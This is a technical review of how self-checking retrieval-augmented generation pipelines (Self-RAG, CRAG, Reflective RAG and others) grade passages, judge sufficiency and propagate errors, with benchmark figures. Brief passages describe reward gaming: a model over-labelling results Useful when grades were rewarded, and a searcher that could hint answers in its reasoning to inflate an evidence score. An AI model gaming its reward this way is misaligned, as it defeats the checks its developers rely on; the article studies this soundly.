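# Error amplification in self-reflective retrieval pipelines

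## How a retrieval pipeline checks its own work, and where errors enter

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages from a search system. The passages can supply current information that the model's training data lack, and they give it a source on obscure subjects, where it often makes things up. The simplest version makes a single pass. A search component, called the retriever, takes the user's question and returns a fixed number of passages, and the model writes an answer from the question and the passages. If the retriever returns the wrong passages, the model still bases its answer on them.

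A single retrieval pass is especially weak on questions that need several facts in sequence. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of the band Radiohead was born. A system has to learn that this is Thom Yorke before it can look up his birthday, because the question does not name him. Each such step is called a hop and usually takes one search. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this dependence between hops as one reason developers moved to systems that search several times, with each query drawing on earlier results.

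In a self-reflective retrieval pipeline, a model judges the evidence or the draft answer, and the system uses that judgement to decide what to do next. These checks are meant to catch errors, but each can itself be wrong, and a wrong judgement changes what the system reads afterwards.

### The decisions in the loop

Mishra and colleagues describe the loop formally. At step *t* the system holds a memory *M*ₜ, which at the start contains only the question. The language model chooses whether to retrieve, reason, call another tool, or stop. Unless it stops, the system adds the result, such as a passage or an intermediate conclusion, to the memory, and the model uses the enlarged memory *M*ₜ₊₁ to choose its next action. When the model stops, it generates a final answer from the current memory. Wrong conclusions enter the memory in the same way as correct ones, and the model uses both in later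 decisions.

Designs differ in which judgements they make explicit. A grader is the model, or part of a model, that scores passages, the evidence as a whole, or a draft. In *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the model writes special tokens that record its verdicts on the passages it retrieves and the sentences it writes. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (CRAG, 2024) uses a separate grader, whose verdict of correct, incorrect or ambiguous determines what happens to the passages. A loop with every check makes seven decisions.

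| Decision | What goes in | What comes out | The two possible mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve or not | The question and any text written so far | A search, or an answer from the model's own knowledge | Skipping a search that the answer needs; searching when the model already knows |
| Grade a passage | The question and one passage | Relevant or irrelevant, or a score | Keeping a useless or misleading passage; discarding one that holds a needed fact |
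| Judge sufficiency | The question and all the passages kept | Enough or not enough, sometimes with a list of gaps | Stopping too early; searching on for nothing |
| Rewrite the query | The question, the evidence and the gap | A new query | Drifting to the wrong subject; repeating a search that has already failed |
| Draft | The question and the evidence | An answer | Asserting what no passage supports; overlooking a fact that is there |
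| Critique | The draft and the evidence | A list of faults, or none | Missing a real fault; finding fault with a correct draft |
| Accept | The draft and the critique | The final answer, or another round | Releasing a wrong answer; sending back a correct one, which revision may then spoil |

Both readers and models can easily confuse relevance with sufficiency. A passage is relevant if it bears on the question, but a set of passages is sufficient only if someone could infer the answer from it. A grader makes a false acceptance when it passes evidence or an answer that isn't good enough.

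The mistakes also differ in whether they end the run. Over-search means searching again when the system could already answer correctly or when no search could help. It takes time and adds text to the context, but the run continues. A premature stop ends the search before the system has found or read the evidence it needs. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) points out that the first stop verdict is final for the whole run. A judge can be right about most of the states it sees, yet one early false positive can still make the system fail the question because the run never reaches the later states.

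### A constructed example

In this invented example, the question is *In what year did the railway station open in the town where the painter Edda Voss was born?* Voss was born in Halmer, whose station opened in 1874. She spent her working life in Brenning, whose station opened in 1891.

In a good run, the system decides to search and sends the query "Edda Voss painter birthplace". The best result is a museum page that calls her "the Brenning painter" and describes her studio there. The passage grader correctly marks the page relevant. The sufficiency grader then finds that it does not say where she was born, so the system searches for "Edda Voss born early life". This search returns a biographical entry that gives her birthplace as Halmer. A third search, for the opening of Halmer station, returns a local history page with the year. The model drafts "1874", the critique step finds a passage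 to support each link in the reasoning, and the system accepts the answer.

The bad run begins with the same query and the same museum page. This time, the sufficiency grader accepts the phrase "the Brenning painter" as enough to establish the birthplace. The next query asks when Brenning station opened. That query is clear, and the retriever returns a page that gives 1891. The passage is relevant to the query, and the draft matches the passage. The critique step finds a source for the date and, if it also accepts the museum page as evidence of the birthplace, it finds a source for the town too. The system returns "1891", with citations.

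Nothing after the first hop looks odd in this run. The critique could have caught the mistake, but Mishra and colleagues warn that a critic with the same biases as the generator may approve its errors, and in many pipelines one model does both jobs. Real runs can fail more visibly. *PRO-Step* (2026) presents a case in which Reason-RAG, the baseline system, targeted the broadcaster NBC in an intermediate hop when it needed CBS, repeated the same futile search four times and then invented an answer. The case was chosen to illustrate a problem the paper proposes to fix, so it is evidence that such runs happen, but not of how often.

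### Propagation, recovery and amplification

An early error propagates if it makes the final answer wrong. The run recovers if the final answer is correct anyway. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, turn this into something measurable. They record each run as a sequence of sub-queries and retrieved passages ending in an answer, damage the record at a chosen hop, and let the same agent carry on from there. Recovery at hop *h* is then

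Recovery(*h*) = Pr[ the final answer is correct | do(*f*, *h*) ],

where do(*f*, *h*) means that the experimenter has put fault *f* into hop *h*, as opposed to finding it there. The distinction matters because faults that occur naturally tend to occur on hard questions, which the system might have failed regardless. Recovery rates in their experiments run from 27% to 98%, depending on the dataset, the kind of fault and the hop.

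An error can propagate without the wrong fact appearing in the answer. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to name the president of the country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Satyo Husodo's birth country. It originally worked through Indonesia and East Timor to the correct answer, Francisco Guterres. When the experimenters replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the second hop's evidence, the agent ran for three more iterations and then reported that the president's name was not provided. The false name appeared in none of its later queries, but the replacement had removed the link to the next hop.

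An error is amplified, not just propagated, when the loop's later decisions cause further errors, so that the system ends up wrong more often than it would without those decisions. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) expresses amplification in teams of agents as the probability that the whole system fails divided by the probability that a single agent fails. For a self-reflective pipeline, the natural denominator is the failure rate of the same system without the extra decision. A ratio above 1 then means that the decision causes more failures than it prevents.

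A wrong answer at the end of a long run doesn't by itself show that checking caused the error, because hard questions produce both long runs and wrong answers. In the Voss example, a one-pass system that received only the museum page might well have failed too, in which case leaving out the sufficiency check would not have helped. To measure the check's effect, an experimenter has to run the same questions through the same model and retriever with and without the check, then count how many answers change from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

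Luo compared Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search, with and without a small judge on 800 HotpotQA questions. The judge, built on Qwen3.5-2B, could end the search early. It turned six correct answers wrong and one wrong answer correct, so total failures rose from 441 to 446, a ratio of about 1.01. The confidence interval for the difference reaches zero. Luo's criterion classed 27 of the judge's 69 early stops as unsafe, but counting all 27 as damage would overstate the harm, because in most of those cases the base system would have failed anyway or the answer was still correct.

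The larger amplification figures reported for teams of agents do not apply to self-reflective retrieval pipelines. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations with the tasks, tools, prompts and computing budgets held fixed. It reports that groups of agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with a central coordinator. These factors describe errors within the record of a run, so they do not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The paper explicitly treats a model that reflects on its own work as a single agent. Its method of holding everything else constant can still be used to study retrieval pipelines.

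Even a matched comparison can be too coarse to identify the cause of errors. *Less Is More* (2026) tests chatbots for static analysis of software. An agentic version built on Qwen 72B matched the expected result on 25.0% of tasks, against 58.3% for a simpler version on the same model. The simpler version solved every task that the agentic one did. This is strong evidence against the agentic design as a whole, but the two versions differ in many design decisions. The paper acknowledges that compounding errors fit the data, but its experiments did not isolate them.

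### What multiplication predicts

Much of the worry about long pipelines comes from a simple calculation. Suppose a run contains four decisions, each right 90% of the time, and nothing repairs a mistake. All four are right in about 66% of runs (0.9⁴). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form. With accuracy *p* at each step, the chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *p*ᵗ, and the length at which that chance falls to *s* is roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). At 90% accuracy per step, the chance of an error-free run drops below half at the seventh step. At 99%, it does so at the 69th, so modest gains in per-step accuracy allow much longer runs without an error.

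The calculation rests on two assumptions, independence and no repair.

Decisions are independent if a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. Real mistakes probably cluster on hard questions, which raises the share of runs with no mistakes. If every mistake fell on the same tenth of the questions, all four decisions would be right 90% of the time. If errors instead lead to more errors, but each decision is 90% reliable when everything before it was right, 66% of runs still have no mistakes. The additional errors occur in the other 34%, including in runs that might otherwise have recovered. In a simple addition task, Sinha and colleagues found that models without a separate reasoning phase made more mistakes when their earlier answers contained more mistakes. Models that reason at length before answering did not.

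The assumption of no repair is too strong for a system built to check itself, and the recovery rates above contradict it. The 66% is also the share of runs with no wrong decisions, which can differ from the share of correct answers. A grader can discard a passage that duplicates another without harming the answer, and a run with four correct decisions can still fail because the corpus never contained the fact. The baseline is useful mainly for measuring how far, and in which direction, a real pipeline departs from it.

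### The benchmarks

Most experiments on these pipelines use three collections of multi-hop questions. Each collection marks the gold evidence, meaning the passages that contain the facts needed to answer each question.

- **HotpotQA.** Crowd workers wrote about 113,000 questions over Wikipedia paragraphs for Yang and colleagues, and marked the supporting sentences. A system either receives ten paragraphs, two of them gold, or has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.
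- **2WikiMultiHopQA.** Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated 192,606 questions from templates, using Wikipedia text and the Wikidata database, and recorded the reasoning path of each as a set of linked facts.
- **MuSiQue.** Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, joined single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, and filtered out those in which a model could answer a later part without the earlier answer. By the count in *ConRAG* (2026), the validation set has 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions.

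That filter matters for studying errors. Trivedi and colleagues cite a HotpotQA question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Only one person in the supplied paragraphs is best known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without working out that the author is Kurt Vonnegut, and a mistake at the first hop doesn't affect the answer. A benchmark with many such questions will overstate a pipeline's ability to recover from errors. All three benchmarks are usually scored by exact match (EM), the share of answers identical to the reference answer apart from case, articles and punctuation.

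### From prompted loops to trained search agents

The early loops ReAct, Self-Ask and IRCoT prompt an existing model to alternate between reasoning and searching, without training it to do so. Self-RAG (2023) and CRAG (2024) trained graders to judge the pipeline's work, which let researchers inspect and test each grader separately.

In 2025 reinforcement learning changed the design again. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a model writes its reasoning and then either a query or an answer. A program runs each query and adds the results to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model answers or reaches its action limit. Training rewards only an exact match on the final answer. *ReSearch* (2025) took a similar approach in parallel, also without worked examples of the reasoning steps. These systems have no separate grader. The model judges the evidence sufficient by writing an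 answer instead of another query, and training does not score that judgment directly. For example, a model that put Edda Voss in the wrong town but reached the correct answer, 1874, by luck would earn full reward.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the best version of Search-R1 averaged 43.1% exact match over seven datasets, against 30.4% for one-pass RAG. IRCoT, which prompts the model to search in a loop without training it to do so, averaged 23.9%, so on this model the untrained loop did worse than a single pass. Search-R1's lead over one-pass RAG doesn't isolate the effect of repeated search, because Search-R1 was trained on HotpotQA and one other test dataset, and the one-pass system was not. On MuSiQue, even Search-R1 reached only 19.6%.

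By late 2026 the loop had grown longer. The agents in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), built on the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron models, see five results per search, each with a title and a 500-character preview, and choose which pages to open. They have up to 20 rounds before a final prompt tells them to answer. Opening a page is another decision of the kind in the table above, and it adds an error that one-pass RAG did not have, since the agent may not open the right page even when the search returns it.

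## Grading the retrieved passages

A retriever returns its best matches for a query even when the corpus holds nothing useful. A passage grader assesses those matches before the model relies on them. The harm from a wrong grade depends on how the pipeline uses it. Self-RAG adds the grade to a score in which other terms can outweigh it, while CRAG uses it to decide which evidence the model sees.

### Self-RAG's reflection tokens

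Asai and colleagues call Self-RAG's special tokens reflection tokens. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to write four kinds.

| Token | What the model judges | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Whether the next sentence needs a search | Yes, no, or continue with the passage already found |
| IsRel | Whether a passage gives useful information for the question | Relevant or irrelevant |
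| IsSup | Whether the passage supports the sentence just written | Fully, partially or not at all |
| IsUse | Whether the response is helpful, true or not | 1 to 5 |

The model writes one sentence at a time. Before each sentence it predicts a Retrieve token, and the system searches if "yes" gets more than a set share of the probability, 20% in most tests. A search normally supplies five passages, and the model works on each separately. It grades the passage's relevance, writes a candidate for the next sentence from that passage, and grades the candidate for support and usefulness. The system then scores all the candidates, keeps the best two and continues from them. With the default weights, the score is

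score = *p*(sentence) + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness.

Here *p*(sentence) is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. Relevance is the probability of "relevant" as a share of the combined probability of the two possible verdicts. Support is the share for "fully supported" plus half the share for "partially supported". Usefulness is the average of the five ratings, weighted by their probabilities and scored from −1 (lowest) to 1 (highest).

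A wrong relevance verdict therefore changes the score by at most one point but doesn't remove the passage, and the other terms can offset that change, whether or not the result is better. Suppose the search for Edda Voss's birthplace also returns a page about a singer of the same name, born in a third town. The model gives that page 0.7 for relevance. The sentence it writes from that page gets 0.98 for support and 0.4 for usefulness, which counts at half weight, for a total of 1.88 before the generation probability. The painter's real biography gets 0.9 for relevance, but it gives the birthplace in a roundabout way, so its sentence gets only 0.75 for support and the same 0.4 for usefulness, for a total of 1.85. If the two sentences are equally probable, the pipeline chooses the singer's birthplace. The support verdict was right because the singer's page does support the sentence, so only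 a lower relevance grade could have prevented the error.

Asai and colleagues also describe a strict mode that drops any candidate the model marks as unsupported. This mode would also keep the sentence about the singer.

Self-RAG depends on its special training. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* tests Self-RAG's procedure on an ordinary Llama 2 7B, which had never learned the tokens. On 1,399 short questions from PopQA, each about a single obscure subject, accuracy was 29.0%, compared with 54.9% for the trained version and 50.5% for the ordinary model with one-pass RAG.

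### What agreement with GPT-4 measures

Asai and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to produce about 3,800 to 19,300 training labels of each kind, then trained a critic, a second copy of Llama 2 7B, to reproduce them. The critic inserted tokens into about 146,000 training texts, and the final model learned from these texts to write the tokens itself. At test time, the final model grades the retrieved passages itself, without the critic.

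Asai and colleagues write that the critic agrees with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most kinds of token, but their appendix shows this for only two of the four, Retrieve (93.8%) and support (93.5%). Agreement was 80.2% on relevance, the grade that matters most for filtering passages, and 73.5% on usefulness.

These figures measure how often the critic agrees with GPT-4. If both accept a misleading page, that counts as a success. A critic with 100% agreement would have copied every mistake GPT-4 made. Estimating the critic's accuracy from its agreement rate requires knowing GPT-4's own error rate, and there is little evidence on that. The researchers checked 20 of GPT-4's labels of each kind by hand and agreed with 19 of the 20 relevance labels.

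If GPT-4 is right 95% of the time, the critic's accuracy on the two-way relevance verdict is between 75.2% (if the critic repeats all of GPT-4's mistakes) and 85.2% (if it repeats none). With a sample of only 20, though, GPT-4's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. Human annotators later checked 50 samples of the final model's output and mostly agreed with its relevance and support tokens. This is reassuring, but the sample is too small to settle the error rate.

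Accuracy and agreement with another model's labels can appear in the same table. *mR²AG* (2024) describes a system that answers questions about images and generates similar tokens. Its relevance tokens were 93.9% and 94.9% accurate on two parts of a benchmark whose annotators had marked the evidence. On a second benchmark, the 91.7% figure measures agreement with GPT-4, which supplied the labels.

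### CRAG's two thresholds

CRAG grades passages with a separate evaluator, a T5-large model with 0.77 billion parameters. CRAG's developers fine-tuned it on the PopQA questions outside the test set. Positive examples came from the Wikipedia page of the question's subject, and negative examples were other search results that resembled the question but were not relevant. The evaluator reads the question with one passage at a time, usually ten per question, and scores each passage from −1 to 1. CRAG then applies two thresholds to the scores to choose a single action.

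| Action | When it fires | Evidence the model receives | Cost if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | At least one passage scores above the upper threshold | The best parts of the retrieved passages | No web search, so a misleading passage may be all the model has |
| Incorrect | Every passage scores below the lower threshold | Web results only | A passage with the answer is gone |
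| Ambiguous | Anything in between | Both | The needed fact survives, among more noise |

The system selects "the best parts" in a second round of grading. It cuts the passages into strips of a few sentences, scores each strip with the same evaluator, drops those below −0.5 and joins up to five of the rest. When it searches the web, ChatGPT reduces the question to keywords and the evaluator again selects from the pages found. Any bias in the evaluator therefore affects the selection more than once. The threshold for a strip is also far lower than the threshold for a passage, which is 0.59 on PopQA, so the second round may well keep text that the first wrongly accepted.

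*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* reports that its T5 evaluator judged retrieved results correctly 84.3% of the time on PopQA. ChatGPT scored 58.0% with a plain prompt, 62.4% when told to reason step by step, and 64.7% with worked examples. The comparison favours T5, which had trained on thousands of questions of the same type. The two may also have applied different criteria, since the prompts asked ChatGPT whether a document had the exact information needed, while T5 had learned to recognise the subject's own page. The result shows that a small specialised grader can beat a general model on the type of question the grader was trained on, but the ChatGPT of that time was far weaker than current models.

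The developers first tried a version with only two actions, Correct and Incorrect. Evaluator errors easily upset it, because every question triggered one action or the other, however uncertain the score. They added a third action, Ambiguous, to reduce this problem. Removing Ambiguous from the finished system lowered PopQA accuracy modestly, from 54.9% to 54.0% with the ordinary Llama 2 7B and from 59.8% to 59.0% with the version tuned for Self-RAG.

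Another of their tests measures the value of choosing an action more directly. When the system took the Ambiguous route for every question, always combining refined passages with web results, it scored 52.7% and 58.0% on the two models. Letting the evaluator choose added about two percentage points, or roughly 25 to 30 questions out of 1,399. Passing on whole documents without refinement lowered the score by more than five points on both models. On this dataset, the evaluator seems to help mostly by trimming text, and rather little by deciding where to look.

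### One false acceptance is enough

The Correct action needs only one passing passage. That protects the system when the evaluator misses a good passage but passes another one, and it exposes the system when all the passages are useless. If the evaluator wrongly accepts each useless passage with probability *a*, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance among *k* passages is

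1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ.

If a grader wrongly accepts 5% of useless passages and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one when all ten passages are useless is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A single acceptance would send the query down the Correct route, where no web search follows.

Mistakes probably cluster here too, because passages retrieved for the same query share words and often a subject. The chance that a question has at least one mistake would stay at 5% if mistakes always came together, and would reach 50% if no two ever fell on the same question. Clustering lowers this chance on average, but on a few questions the evaluator accepts nearly everything.

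The Incorrect action, by contrast, requires all ten passages to score below the lower threshold. Even if each useless passage does so 90% of the time, ten useless passages all do so in only 35% of cases, again assuming independence. Most wholly useless results are therefore graded Ambiguous or Correct.

The same formula applies to false rejections in a pipeline that discards every passage its grader rejects. If a question depends on three gold passages and each has a 10% chance of rejection, the pipeline loses at least one of them 27% of the time. A stricter grader accepts fewer irrelevant passages but rejects more gold ones, and the added rejections affect multi-hop questions most because answering them requires several passages.

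Small models that grade from a prompt, without special training, have error rates well above 5%. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares four open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with human relevance labels from two years of a standard search evaluation. When asked for a yes or no, the models wrongly accepted between 18.6% and 44.8% of all passages and wrongly rejected between 1.7% and 11.1%. Because the first range is a share of all passages, including relevant ones, the false-acceptance rate on useless passages must be at least as high. At 18.6%, the formula gives an 87% chance that at least one of ten useless passages gets through.

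Confidence scores offer little help in filtering out false acceptances, because the models were about as confident in those as in correct ones. When the models graded on a four-point scale, Gemma-3-4B gave an average probability of 0.989 to its false acceptances on the 2019 data and 0.987 to its correct ones. Qwen-3-8B gave 0.976 and 0.977. CRAG's Ambiguous action relies on doubtful cases getting middling scores. A trained scorer like T5 might assign such scores more reliably than a prompted model, but this has to be checked on the data in question.

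### What a reproduction of CRAG found

In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) reran the system with the original evaluator and a different generator, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini. On 1,385 PopQA questions, the system scored 54.4%, against 51.4% for a baseline that used the top passage. The main run had no web search, so Phi-3-mini answered from memory whenever the evaluator rejected every retrieved passage.

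| Action | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 754 | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous | 379 | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 252 | 36.1% |

The evaluator clearly separates questions that the system will answer well from those that it won't. Yalavarthi also compares CRAG's 78.1% with the baseline's 51.4% and presents the difference as an improvement of 26.7 points. But the 78.1% covers only the 754 questions for which the evaluator graded a passage Correct, while the 51.4% covers all questions. The baseline would also have done well on questions with a good passage. A fair comparison needs the baseline's score on the same 754 questions, which Yalavarthi does not give. The totals suggest a smaller effect, since CRAG answered only about 41 more questions correctly than the baseline over the whole set. If the entire gain came from the Correct group, the baseline would have scored about 73% there, five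 points below CRAG. The gap could be wider only if CRAG did worse than the baseline on the other questions.

Adding a Wikipedia search raised accuracy on the Ambiguous cases from 19.3% to 23.0%, a gain of about 14 questions, but overall accuracy fell from 54.4% to 53.2%, a loss of about 17. If the search had affected only the Ambiguous cases, overall accuracy should have risen by a point. Either about 31 correct answers were lost elsewhere or the two runs differed in another way. Each setup ran only once, so a change of this size may be partly noise. Still, the case for searching more based on the grader's output has to rest on overall accuracy, which fell here.

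### Graders that match names

The evaluator's success varied greatly with the type of question. With CRAG, Phi-3-mini correctly answered 85.8% of the 274 questions about countries, 73.0% of the 196 about sports, and 28.9% of the 90 about directors, the last most often after an Ambiguous verdict. On the 40 questions about religion, the evaluator chose Correct more often than any other action, but the system answered only two (5.0%) correctly. Yalavarthi suggests that the passages were on the right subject but did not contain the answer.

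Yalavarthi examined what the evaluator responds to using SHAP, a method that assigns each word a share of the score according to how the score changes when words are hidden. When the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" was paired with Feilden's own Wikipedia article, the word "Henry" raised the score by 0.150. With an article on mitochondria, the same word lowered it by 0.280. A passage that correctly answered "Who directed Titanic?" scored low, and the first part of the film's name lowered the score by 0.459. Yalavarthi concludes that the evaluator mainly checks whether the names in the question and passage match, and is not very sensitive to meaning. This conclusion rests on nine hand-picked cases, but the training labels make it plausible. If any passage from the subject's own page counts as a positive example, the evaluator can reach a low training error by looking for the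 subject's name.

Yu and colleagues found a related weakness in their prompted models in a controlled experiment. They took passages that both the humans and the model had marked as irrelevant and added a single sentence at the start. When that sentence was the query, Gemma gave most of the passages the top grade, while Mistral-7B and Qwen were less affected. A sentence that only listed the query's words also raised grades in some models, though Qwen still rejected most of those passages.

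A grader that looks for names is especially problematic on multi-hop questions. In the Voss example, the museum page names the painter and would pass. The page that gives the opening year of Halmer station doesn't mention her, so a grader that compares it with the original question is likely to reject it. Grading each passage against the current sub-query avoids this problem, but a bad sub-query then makes the grade unreliable, as in the run that went astray to Brenning.

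Graders are also less reliable on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. On ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, the CRAG evaluator returned Ambiguous for 88.3%. Yalavarthi attributes this to the evaluator's training on questions about named subjects. The thresholds may also explain part of the figure. The reproduction kept the PopQA values of 0.59 and −0.99, whereas the original system used 0.5 and −0.91 for these questions, and both differences widen the range of scores graded Ambiguous. The Ambiguous grades did not visibly reduce accuracy. Phi-3-mini scored 85.2% with CRAG and 84.8% without it, probably because its training had already covered most of the science.

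The original results outside PopQA look much better. Using the Llama 2 tuned for Self-RAG, CRAG raised ARC-Challenge accuracy from 53.2% to 68.6%, with an evaluator that had never trained on science questions. The whole system, including web search and refinement, can therefore help on unfamiliar material, but this doesn't show that the grades were right, because the developers measured the evaluator's own accuracy only on PopQA. They also chose the thresholds for each dataset by experiment, so anyone moving the grader to a new subject first needs some labelled questions from that subject.

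### Training on the effect of a passage

Self-RAG's labels record GPT-4's judgement of a passage, and CRAG's record which page it came from. Neither depends on whether the passage helps the model to answer. *Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a shift in the field from relevance to utility, meaning a passage's contribution to a good answer. It trains a small selector to copy a large model's utility judgements, so the labels still come from a model. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines utility more strictly. A passage must help to produce a correct and complete answer and must also add information the model lacks, so the right grade depends on which model will use the passage.

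Both methods can judge passages using a provisional answer drawn from the retrieved text. This gives the grader a clearer criterion, but if the provisional answer is wrong, the grader may rate passages that agree with it as useful.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective RAG*, derive labels from a measured effect. Their model grades each search result as Useful, Redundant or Confusing. To correct the grades before training, they compute how much the result changes the model's perplexity on the reference answer. Perplexity is a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, and is low when the model finds the text likely. For the result of search *t* and reference answer *A*, the change is

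Δₜ = log PPL(*A* | run without result *t*) − log PPL(*A* | run with it).

A positive value means that the result made the right answer more likely. The label Useful goes to results in the top half of the positive values, Confusing to those in the most harmful half of the negative values, and Redundant to those closest to zero. The model then resamples the rest of the run to fit the corrected label, and trains on the runs that end in a correct answer. The calculation needs no outside expert, but it does need the reference answer, so the model can only imitate it once in use. Because training keeps only successful runs, it also includes few examples where a passage misled the model and it never recovered.

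The grade has one fixed consequence. If the latest result is Confusing and the model tries to answer anyway, the system forces it to continue, normally with another search. One HotpotQA question was about the release year of the sequel to a film with a character called Johnny 5. The first search returned a page about the comedy *Johnny English Reborn*. The model graded it Confusing but still tried to answer "1986". The forced search found *Short Circuit 2*, and the model changed its answer to 1988, the correct year.

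With Qwen2.5-7B, Reflective RAG reached 30.75% exact match on HotpotQA, compared with 29.09% for Search-R1, and its average over five datasets was about one point higher. With the 3B model, the average gain was two points. Leaving out the label correction lowered the 3B model's HotpotQA score from 28.44% to 25.46%, so label quality seems to matter. Wu and colleagues trained each model once, which makes the one-point differences uncertain.

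Their test of the forced search raises doubt about how much the grade contributes. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the 7B model scored 26.7% without forced searches, 30.3% when a Confusing verdict triggered them, and 31.3% when the system forced an extra search whatever the verdict. On Natural Questions, which is mostly single-hop, the figures were 35.6%, 37.7% and 37.3%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from searching again, and the grade mainly prevents unnecessary searches.

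Reflective RAG's reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer and the right format, but not the grades themselves. Wu and colleagues had tried rewarding the grades, but the model marked too many results Useful and avoided the other two labels, which is the kind of false acceptance that grading should prevent. They settled on a penalty that keeps the grades close to their meaning from the first stage of training and weakens over time.

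*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) also scores documents by how likely they make the reference answer, but it shows the scoring model only the question and the documents. If the scoring model also saw the searching model's reasoning and queries, the searching model could raise its score by hinting at possible answers in its reasoning, even when the search had failed. Reflective RAG includes the full run in its measure, but it uses the measure to set training labels rather than as a reward, so the model has no incentive to exploit it. The reasoning can still distort a label, since a passage may look redundant merely because the model had already guessed the answer.

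Training a model to grade as it searches can also go wrong over long runs. In *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) retrained two such systems, AutoRefine and ReSeek, on Qwen2.5-7B with up to 32 turns per question. AutoRefine ended up making fewer than one search per question on average, and ReSeek's validation scores fell towards zero late in training. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, with GPT-4.1 judging the answers, AutoRefine scored 35.6% and ReSeek 43.6%, below the 48.4% of Search-R1, which has no separate grading step. Both beat Search-R1 on Natural Questions. Lee and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, under longer runs than those systems had previously used. They attribute the collapse to the text that each judgement adds to the context. Their own system judges a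 run only after the run has produced an answer.

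## Deciding that the evidence is enough

Even perfect relevance grades for each passage are not enough to determine when a pipeline should stop searching. In the Voss example, the museum page is relevant because it describes the painter's studio in Brenning, and the page on Brenning station is relevant to the query that found it. But the two pages cannot answer the question because neither gives her birthplace. The evidence is sufficient only when the system has both the biography that places her birth in Halmer and the page that gives the year Halmer station opened.

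### A definition that does not need the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made this idea measurable. It defines a question as having sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in that context. A plausible answer must, among other things, be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. On multi-hop questions, a reader may combine facts from the context but may not supply missing links. If the context includes only the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York, it does not establish where Bob was born.

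The definition does not require *A*′ to be true. A pipeline can therefore use it to find gaps in the evidence without knowing the right answer, but cannot use it to detect false evidence. If a web page wrongly gave Voss's birthplace as Brenning, that page and the Brenning station page would be sufficient for the answer "1891", and a perfect sufficiency judge would accept them.

To label cases in bulk, Joren and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether each context was sufficient. It agreed with human labels on 93.0% of 115 cases. The reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly accepted about four of some 53 insufficient cases, or 7 to 8%. FLAMe, a cheaper grader with 24 billion parameters, wrongly accepted about ten (19%). FLAMe cannot read long contexts, so the researchers split them into chunks and accepted the whole context if any chunk passed. One wrongly accepted chunk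 is therefore enough for the whole context to pass, as with CRAG's passages, and the grader cannot combine facts from different chunks.

Gemini labelled the context sufficient for 77.4% of questions in FreshQA, where people had chosen the web pages, but for only about 44% in samples from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The MuSiQue figure is surprisingly low, because the questions came from the benchmark's answerable subset and the researchers used the passages supplied with them. Either many of those passages leave a link unstated, or Gemini is too strict on multi-hop questions. None of the 115 human-labelled cases came from either dataset, so the 93% figure can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

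### What insufficient evidence does to answers

Insufficient evidence can be worse than no evidence, because it encourages a model to answer when it would otherwise have declined. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a post by two of the *Sufficient Context* researchers, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The Gemma model in that study is the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but the post does not name the dataset.

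In the study's breakdown, the percentage without context covers the whole dataset, while the percentage with insufficient context covers only the questions whose passages did not contain enough information, which may well be harder. But this difference cannot explain the whole rise. On MuSiQue, the insufficient group makes up 55.4% of the questions. Even if every wrong answer Gemma gave there without context fell in that group, its error rate on the group would be 10.2/0.554, or about 18%. The limit is about the same on HotpotQA and 45% on FreshQA, where the group is smallest. All three are well below 66.1%, so adding insufficient context did make Gemma answer wrongly more often, though the size of the increase cannot be calculated from these figures.

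Other models also declined to answer less often once they had passages to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. These models are from 2024, and later ones may behave differently.

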